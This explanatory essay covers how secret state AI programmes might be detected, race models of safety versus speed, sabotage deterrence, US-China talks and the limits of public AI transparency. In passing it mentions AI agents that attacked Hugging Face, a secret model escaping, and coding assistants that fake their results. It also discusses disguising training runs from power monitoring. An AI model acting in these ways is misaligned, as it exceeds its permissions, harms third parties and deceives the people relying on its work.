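Nobody has publicly found a secret frontier programme. How much this should reassure us depends on how likely observers would be to find one if it existed. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

Suppose we put the chance that a country has a secret programme at 5%, and watchers would catch 80% of such programmes. If they see nothing there, the chance falls to about 1%. Among 1,000 such countries, 50 would have a programme and 950 would not. Watchers would find 40 of the 50 programmes and miss 10, so they would see nothing in 960 countries, 10 of which have a programme.

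If watchers would catch only 20% of hidden programmes, they would miss 40 of the 50. The chance that a programme exists, given that nothing has been seen, is then 40 in 990, or about 4%, barely below the initial 5%. In general, if p is the initial chance that a programme exists and d is the chance of detecting it if it does, the chance after seeing nothing is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

| Chance that watchers would catch a programme | Belief after seeing nothing, starting from 5% | Belief after seeing nothing, starting from 30% |
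|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 26% |
| 80% | 1% | 8% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 4% |

The last row uses a real target from international nuclear safeguards, which is about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). But nuclear inspectors can visit declared sites and take measurements, which nobody can do for AI.

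The right row depends on the size of the programme. 80% is probably too low for one as large as New Carlisle, and 20% may be too high for one with 5,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building. The argument that a country has no secret AI programme because we would have seen it may therefore be right about large programmes and wrong about small ones.

Using several methods at once raises the chance of detection, but by less than it would if the methods were independent. If chip records, satellites and informants each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a programme, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time. The actual chance would be lower, because a programme small enough to escape the satellites also buys fewer chips and employs fewer people, so the other two methods are more likely to miss it too.

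The public also has to allow for agencies that find a programme and don't announce it. If agencies would detect 80% of programmes but announce only half of those, the public would hear about 40%. Someone who put the chance of a hidden programme at 5% should then lower that estimate only to about 3% after hearing no announcement.

### Two programmes that stayed hidden

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines but also secretly developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

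Western governments had long suspected that the Soviet Union was cheating. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The West learned what Biopreparat really did only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin publicly admitted the biological weapons programme in 1992.

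Iran began working on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in 1985 and concealed the work for 18 years. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors who followed this up discovered the concealment in 2003. Some of the testing had taken place in a Tehran workshop that Iran had described as a watch factory. Iran then built a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The American, British and French leaders exposed it in September 2009, after their intelligence agencies had watched the site for some time.

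| Programme | Began | Became public | Hidden from the public for | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 1973 or 1974 | 1992 | About 18 years | A defector in 1989, then an official admission |
| Iran's centrifuge work | 1985 | 2003 | 18 years | Inspections after the news about Natanz |
| Natanz | About 2000 | August 2002 | About 2 years | An exiled opposition group |
| Fordow | About 2006 | September 2009 | About 3 years | Western intelligence agencies |

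In Iran, the large plants stayed hidden for much less time than the small-scale work that preceded them, which fits the idea that larger programmes are easier to detect. Biopreparat is a clear counterexample, because it was enormous and ran for about 15 years before Western governments had a witness. Satellites could photograph its buildings, but a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

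If Western governments had a 50% chance each year of discovering what Biopreparat did, its chance of staying secret for 15 years would have been about one in 33,000. With a 5% chance of discovery each year, it would have been 46%. The true annual figure was therefore probably closer to 5%, although Biopreparat is famous partly because it stayed secret for so long. At 5% a year, watchers would have only a 14% chance of catching a three-year programme, which is worse than the most pessimistic row of the probability table. We also cannot learn from programmes that nobody has exposed, so the known cases probably make detection look easier than it is.

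A secret frontier data centre would need a large building and specialised equipment that few countries can make, as Natanz did, but it would also have an excellent cover story, as Biopreparat did, because thousands of ordinary data centres look similar and use the same equipment. AI also develops faster than nuclear or biological weapons did. Fordow stayed hidden from the public for three years, which is long enough to build a gigawatt data centre and train a model in it.

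### What watchers would miss

A state might not need a secret building, because it could use part of a publicly known data centre. A tenth of Colossus 2 equals 150,000 H100s. If each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, they could perform the computation that Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-5 in about two weeks. The fans and vapour from the cooling system would look the same as usual. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much.

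A data centre's electricity use could help show whether it is training AI. During training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results, which gives their power use a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether this rhythm can be recognised from a site's main meter even if the operator tries to disguise it. With the best disguise the researchers found, 13% of training runs escaped detection over a day of observation. The researchers set the test to raise a false alarm for only one in a thousand runs without training, but other machines with a similar rhythm can also cause false alarms.

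That is a good result for a treaty inspector, but a foreign government would first have to get the meter readings, and even then it would learn only that someone was training a model, which is no surprise at a commercial data centre. To find out that the customer was an intelligence agency, it would need contracts, intercepted messages or an informant inside the company.

Better algorithms are even harder to detect. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. At 1.3 kilowatts each, eight H100s use about as much electricity as ten American homes. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a state that wanted to confirm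 a discovery would eventually have to test it on more chips. It could do this in a data centre it already ran for other purposes.

A state can also get a small lead by getting early access to a company's model, removing the usual restrictions or training it further on classified data. This would take far fewer chips and staff than building the model did, and the weights can arrive in a few briefcases, as o3's did at Los Alamos.

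## How secrecy changes the race

A laboratory that doesn't know how far its rivals have got must decide how much care to take without knowing whether the delay would let one of them finish first. Researchers who have modelled such races find that secrecy only sometimes makes them more dangerous, though many people expect it to because each side fears the worst about the other. Two rivals who know they are almost level may take bigger risks than two who have to guess how close they are.

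### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to make the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability, which is how good it is at building AI without precautions. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins.

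The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it fails, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds it as bad as a disaster.

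Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader wins, and the laggard can expect s(1 − e), where e is its enmity. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

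The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or 1 if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. Staying behind is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the laggard gains nothing by cutting safety. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. The leader therefore accepts a 60% chance of disaster even though it is ahead and both teams know it. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the leader's safety to 0.8.

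### Why knowing more can be more dangerous

The same model also has a version in which each team knows only its own capability, and another in which no team knows any capability, including its own. The model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum called μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is large, differences in capability can far exceed what a team could gain by cutting corners. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams.

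| Enmity | μ | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low. Since the more capable team wins, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. If capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close, even if both teams are strong. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. At an enmity of 1, doubling μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk by three quarters when capabilities are private, but by less than half when they are public.

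Public knowledge is safer in the top row, where a leader that knows it is ahead by 0.5 or more can be completely safe. If teams knew only their own capability, even the strongest possible team would choose a safety level of just 0.67, because its rival might be almost as strong.

In this model, complete ignorance is never the most dangerous condition and is usually the safest, because a team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting a corner would change the result. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this condition, since teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. AI companies now have a much better idea of what they will gain from a larger training run. Secrecy between states resembles the version in which each team knows only its own capability, so the model supports secrecy only in some circumstances.

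Extra competitors usually raise the risk. At an enmity of 1 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five raises it from 23% to 45% when capabilities are public and from 8% to 33% when they are private. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would be easier for two companies than for two hostile states.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win by luck. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

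1 / (1 + 2.718^(−md)).

The number m measures decisiveness, which is how reliably a higher score leads to victory. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state has a 50% chance of winning when m is 0, 73% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the effect of luck disappears and the formula for the leader's safety level becomes Δ/e again.

The two models agree that enmity makes a race more dangerous, that rivals who know they are close can drive each other to cut corners, and that teams are at least as safe knowing nobody's capability as knowing only their own. They differ on whether secrecy is safer than openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that this depends on enmity and on how much capability matters (μ). Emery-Xu and colleagues show that it also depends on luck, which matters less as m rises. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, openness is more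 dangerous than secrecy when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. At an m of 6, a score advantage of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning.

When luck matters a lot, cutting corners only slightly improves a state's chance of winning. Two states that know they are level will then both become much more careful. If a state knows only that it is weak, its caution will increase less, because it still expects to be well behind and needs to make up the difference.

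It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while nobody knows which approach will work, and high once the remaining steps are clear. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the Americans could forecast quite accurately how long the work would take. Writing in 2023, they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, and warned against hype that might make governments rush. AI has since advanced much faster than those experts expected, which makes high decisiveness more plausible and weakens the model's case for openness. A secret discovery that made training far cheaper would make the race less decisive, because it would be a matter of luck that nobody could predict from how laboratories rank today.

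The historical examples in the 2023 paper also suggest that secrecy can either speed up a race or prevent one. During the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but hid how few it had, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals did not know what it had. When the Soviet Union openly launched the first satellite, the United States hurried to launch its own within four months.

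These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because the researchers chose them to fit. Even so, the missile case does not fit very well. Soviet leaders were bluffing, and the model doesn't allow for bluffing because it treats a state's capability as either known or unknown.

Outsiders can test released AI systems but not unreleased ones, so the real race falls between the models of the race in which capabilities are public and those in which they are private. No one can convert a lead of a few months into a number like 0.2 for use in these models. They can show whether a change raises or lowers the risk of an AI disaster, but not how large that risk is.

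### Does the winner take everything?

Both models assume that caution slows developers down. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives some evidence for this in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new AI model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held AI models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. Safety work can also help a company compete, because customers don't want a coding assistant that fakes its results, so the trade-off between caution and speed is probably less strict than in the two models.

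The models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that the danger grows when the loser can cause one too. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both are less cautious. This version is closer to AI, where a company can cause serious harm with a model that is not the best.

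The most important assumption is that one side wins a single, enormous prize. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, writes that believers in such a prize expect AGI to give its first owner attacks that no other state can stop, a defence against nuclear missiles, explosive economic growth and the power to manipulate other countries' politics. A state that expected a rival to gain all this would have an enmity close to 1.

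James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection, argues that nuclear weapons make such dominance very unlikely. To escape the threat of retaliation, the winner would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one it launched. In a surprise attack, the winner would have to locate submarines, mobile launchers and buried stores at the same moment, and it could not rehearse this under real conditions. The rival could add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port.

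Fearon points out that North Korea's nuclear forces protect it from invasion by far richer states, despite its tiny economy. A rich state with AGI would face the same obstacle. He also notes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. The US armed forces' slow adoption of ordinary chatbots supports this second point.

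Fearon's argument covers only the conquest of nuclear-armed states, so countries without nuclear weapons can take little comfort from it. It also does not rule out that AGI could help terrorists make biological weapons, which Fearon considers the more serious danger. In an interview with Rodriguez, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani agree that nuclear deterrence is the central issue, and say that AI could make one state unrivalled if it undermined that deterrence.

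Others doubt that the winner's advantage would last or quickly become military power. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises a belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" its lead through chip design, cloud computing and research. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI would bring strategic surprise only if its uses were visible and part of a country's military capabilities. On that view, a secret model that an army had not yet learned to use would not frighten rivals or help win battles.

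Supporters of the winner-takes-all view can answer that a self-improving AGI would turn a lead of months into one of years. Nobody can rule this out, but the rival would also be using its own models to speed up research, and would keep gaining part of the leader's progress through open publication, theft and distillation. The first country to reach AGI could plausibly gain a large advantage, but permanent control over other nuclear powers is much less plausible.

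This matters in the models because enmity depends partly on the size of the prize. If two states with a gap of 0.2 stop believing that the winner will dominate the loser, and their enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. Leaders' beliefs about AGI are therefore as important as its actual effects. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants' views about the first mover's advantage affected how seriously they considered actions that would help the United States in AI but might destabilise its relations with China.

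### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI proposed a way for states to live with this fear. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival alone builds an AI that is better than people in every strategically important field. Other states would therefore stop the project by force. They could begin by quietly spoiling a training run and, if that failed, attack data centres or power supplies. If every state knows this, none has much reason to try for dominance.

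Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects has some advantages over a treaty. It doesn't require states to trust each other or let inspectors into their laboratories. Large data centres are also difficult to defend. A state that expects sabotage might develop AI more slowly and openly to reassure its rivals.

The main objection to deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage is that states can only sabotage projects they know about. They would have to act before the dangerous system exists, using intelligence about what might be happening inside a building. Nuclear deterrence does not require guessing when a rival is about to finish an invention, because the defender retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. The threat of sabotage also gives a state a reason to hide its chips or spread them over small sites.

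A state needs less evidence before it attacks if its leaders believe the race is winner-takes-all. Suppose, using invented numbers, they think losing the race would do their country 100 units of harm, while a strike would do it 20 and would certainly work. Attacking would then mean less harm on average if they thought the chance that the rival was about to win was above 20%. If they thought losing would do only 40 units of harm, they would need to be more than 50% sure. An ambiguous satellite photograph might be enough to justify a strike in the first case but not in the second.

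Mueller also argues that a victim may not know who corrupted its training run, or whether it was an accident, so it may retaliate against the wrong country or not at all. Even a successful attack would probably delay a large country's programme by only a few years, since the government could take over the surviving chips and concentrate them on one project. The threat of sabotage may discourage an open, concentrated bid for dominance, but it works poorly against a secret one.

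### Planning for espionage and strikes

In *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security in August 2026, Jacob Stokes proposes that the US government prepare for China reaching AGI first. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, does not think AGI would automatically bring dominance, and his options include diplomacy as well as force. He wants officials to hold an exercise on how they might intervene, and to consider stealing the Chinese technology. He thinks China's record of taking American secrets would justify the theft, but he acknowledges that American intelligence has not been organised for that kind of spying for decades.

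The harsher options are sabotage by infiltrators or hackers and, at the extreme, missiles and bombs. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that physical attacks would be the most dangerous choice. Stokes asks the government to study strikes as a last resort, though the headline makes the report sound like a call for war.

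The best argument for this planning is that a crisis is a bad time to start it. Officials who plan in advance might discover that they lack the evidence to justify an attack, or that no available attack would work. Espionage could also correct exaggerated fears, like those of the missile gap.

TechRadar asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI. This would be especially hard in the scenario Stokes considers in the report, a surprise Chinese breakthrough, because such an advance would leave the fewest traces. Iran hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf with missiles in 2026, which shows that such buildings are vulnerable, but the Gulf states have no nuclear weapons. An attack on data centres inside China could start a war between two nuclear powers over a capability that might not exist.

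Chinese officials can read the report too, and they may conclude that they should move their most important chips underground or prepare similar strikes on the United States. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes the general problem, in which one side's reasonable precaution looks like aggression to the other. Espionage is less likely to start a war, but it may not calm the race. Leaders can relax if spies report that the rival is far behind, but both models suggest that they may cut more corners if the rival appears almost level.

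### Openness, common rules and resilience

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, takes almost the opposite view to those who fear a fast race. In the 2025 collection she argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states don't know what their rivals can do. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to repeated crises. In her view, a faster race would shorten the period before AGI if states could see test results and the scale of each other's training. She also hopes that AGI itself would help leaders predict how a rival would respond to a threat.

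Kreps's argument is strongest on accidental war, because a government that can follow its rival's progress is less likely to mistake a new data centre for a bid for world domination. But Brundage objects that speed itself leads companies and states to cut corners, and in models of the race, openness can also make close rivals more reckless. The best Chinese AI models are probably only months behind the American ones, so the United States and China may be close enough for this to be a problem. Kreps also put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway and there will be less to gain by hurrying.

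Brundage would rather have common safety rules, with independent checks and penalties for breaking them. He thinks the United States and China could agree to keep humans in control of AI, protect the most capable models from theft and restrict help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Neither country would benefit if the other lost control of its AI or let terrorists steal it. A state could follow these rules in its public laboratories and break them in a hidden one, so he also wants inspectors to account for as much of the world's computing power as possible.

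Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors, propose a smaller club of leading states and companies, which they call an AI cartel. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets. Members would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance with special hardware or digital marks that others could check. A state could then show that a civilian system was harmless without revealing everything about it. But an intelligence agency could run an unmarked copy of a civilian model on a classified network, as it can today, and the scheme would then wrongly reassure others that the model was only in civilian use.

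Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, ask instead how a country could withstand a rival's success or an attack on its own AI industry. They propose making that industry more resilient, drawing on the Cold War idea that a state which can survive a first strike has less reason to panic. Backup data centres and better protection against hackers would be useful even if the intelligence about a rival proved wrong. A country that expected to survive coming second would also mind a rival's victory less, which makes everyone safer in the models.

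Resilience is expensive, though, and the country has to build it before an attack. Mueller warns that an attacker can choose among many targets, including power lines, chip factories and researchers, so protecting only some of them may achieve little. Spending money and time on protection also slows a country's own progress, and leaders who believe in a decisive first-mover advantage will be reluctant to accept that delay.

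### The talks between Trump and Xi

The United States and China have begun to talk about these risks. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Axios reported that the US had announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi that month.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to a December article by Catherine Thorbecke. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks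 included that agreement.

An incident channel could be valuable even if the United States and China agree on little else. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had hit a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American military operation. The two governments could have used a quick call to establish what had happened, without either revealing how good its best model was. That avoids the problem in the race models, where learning that a rival is close can make a state less careful.

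A state whose secret model escaped might not want to use the channel, because it would have to admit that the model existed. If it stayed silent, its rival might suspect an attack, but the rival might not believe the explanation either. Brundage also worries that fights between automated systems could escalate before officials have time to phone each other. The channel is therefore more useful for accidents involving companies and publicly known models than for the secret programmes that frighten governments most.

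Some people want the wider dialogue to go further. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University argues that AI safety belongs in top-level talks because cyberattacks, biological dangers and accidents with autonomous weapons would cross borders. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case and recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of checking compliance. Talks take few resources and give technical experts time to work out the details before politicians need them. The main objection is that neither country has accepted any limit that the other can check, and each could use the talks to gain time while continuing its secret work.

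Anthropic supports safety talks with China but argues that they are more likely to succeed if the United States first secures its lead, partly through tighter controls on chips. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competition, but the 2013 model gives the argument some support, because a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But the controls may also increase enmity. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4. A desperate laggard may also be more willing to gamble. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, but a capable and very hostile one might not wait.

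A leader could instead offer the laggard benefits for staying out of the most dangerous part of the race. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. This resembles the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons get help with nuclear power. When the rewards for being first are high, the bargain can hold only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. China and the United States would therefore have to agree roughly on how far apart they are, which is difficult while both keep their best models secret.

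## What the public can know and how it has misjudged the pace

Governments can use spies and classified briefings to learn how far their rivals have got. Everyone else relies on what companies publish, what officials release and what insiders let slip. These sources give a fairly good picture of released models and a poor one of unreleased or military models. Secrecy only partly explains why people have misjudged the pace of AI, since many of the worst forecasts were about results that companies published.

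### Where outsiders get their information

| Channel | What outsiders can learn | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Test scores and risk assessments | Evidence the company prefers to leave out |
| Outside evaluators | An independent judgement | Whatever the company withholds or blacks out |
| Disclosure laws | Safety plans, and reports on released models | Details of models used only inside a company or by the military |
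| Securities filings | Revenue, spending and risks to investors | Technical detail, and any developer that sells no shares to the public |
| Staff who speak out | How worried insiders are | The evidence behind the worry, which contracts or secrecy laws often protect |
| Leaks | Names, dates and fragments of documents | The context, and confirmation that the leak is genuine |
| Legislators and lawsuits | Testimony, and lists of the documents officials hold | Classified contents |

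When researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public learned how worried some researchers were, but not what the newest models could do.

Leaks can be more specific. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos preview, uses leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than the company's earlier ones. Outsiders could not confirm this, but if it is true, some of the model's sudden improvement may have come from a one-off increase in size, and later models might improve more slowly.

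### What METR saw at Anthropic

Company reports can make AI progress look slower or faster than it is. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about the risk of AI automating AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little information about the overall risk, and partly on internal tests that the public could not see.

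Anthropic also seemed to claim that Mythos made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely and gives a rough guess of 1.55 times. Outsiders could not check either number.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed most of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research.

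Unreleased models were an important part of the evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once the internal models are included. Secrecy had therefore hidden a change in the pace of progress. Thezvi notes that even METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

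Employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR found that progress had only doubled. Both could be true, because if AI made half the work 12 times faster and did nothing for the other half, the whole job would go less than twice as fast. The figure of 12 also comes from informal polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

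In return for access, METR agreed that Anthropic could black out anything not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could still publish its conclusions and say how much they depended on the missing material. In its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR would like.

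Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and for free use of their models. It still criticised Anthropic's August risk report. After reading both the public and private versions, it said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. The headline estimate is probably the best available for any leading company, but it covers only one.

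Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from reading the assessment, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Because investors can sue over misleading statements, companies have a reason to be careful in securities filings, which intelligence agencies don't have to make.

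### The secret framework for testing models

The US government tests some models before release but publishes little about how. In June 2026 officials told CAISI, its civilian testing office, to stop publishing assessments while they carried out President Trump's order on voluntary testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. However, CAISI and its British counterpart later published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

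The government finished its testing framework by the beginning of August. It briefed a handful of companies and told them it would not release the document, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. As CBS News explains, neither the government nor the companies have to publish test results or even disclose that a test took place. The public knows that GPT-6 Astra went through a review because OpenAI's chief executive chose to mention it.

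The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the secret US AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and later sued. In September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower list of documents, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found.

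The refusal came with an index, so outsiders did learn something. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages long, covers the legal authority for the framework.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release.

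The government argued that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". It said it withheld the messages partly because the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. For the draft order, it cited the confidentiality of presidential and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments.

The framework may also miss the most capable models. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". Its *Under the Radar* estimates that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. In his order, Trump asks for access before a company gives a model to outside partners, so a company that keeps a model to itself may never have to show it to anyone. The order mentions models "under development", but it is unclear whether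 officials can test those. The June export controls had a similar gap. According to a leaked copy of the letter, they applied only to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic's foreign employees could apparently still have used a better successor.

The institute goes too far in describing undisclosed models as entirely unknown to the government. OpenAI and Anthropic told the NSA about the encryption weaknesses that their unreleased models found. But they chose to do so, and another company might not. The institute also mentions Safe Superintelligence, a well-known laboratory that has never released a model and so has never had to submit one.

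### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It covers models trained with more than 100 trillion trillion operations. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, GPT-5 would have fallen below that threshold.

These developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. It has to cover how they protect unreleased weights and control internal use, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Developers may black out parts to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before they make it available to third parties (Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025)), so a model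 that never leaves the company does not need one.

State officials learn more than the public does. California's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to the legislature's own analysis of the bill. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual report on serious safety incidents.

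New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and borrows much of California's approach. Developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, and must publish a report before deploying a new model, according to *The RAISE Act* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). They have 72 hours to report a serious incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California. Legislators dropped plans for independent audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

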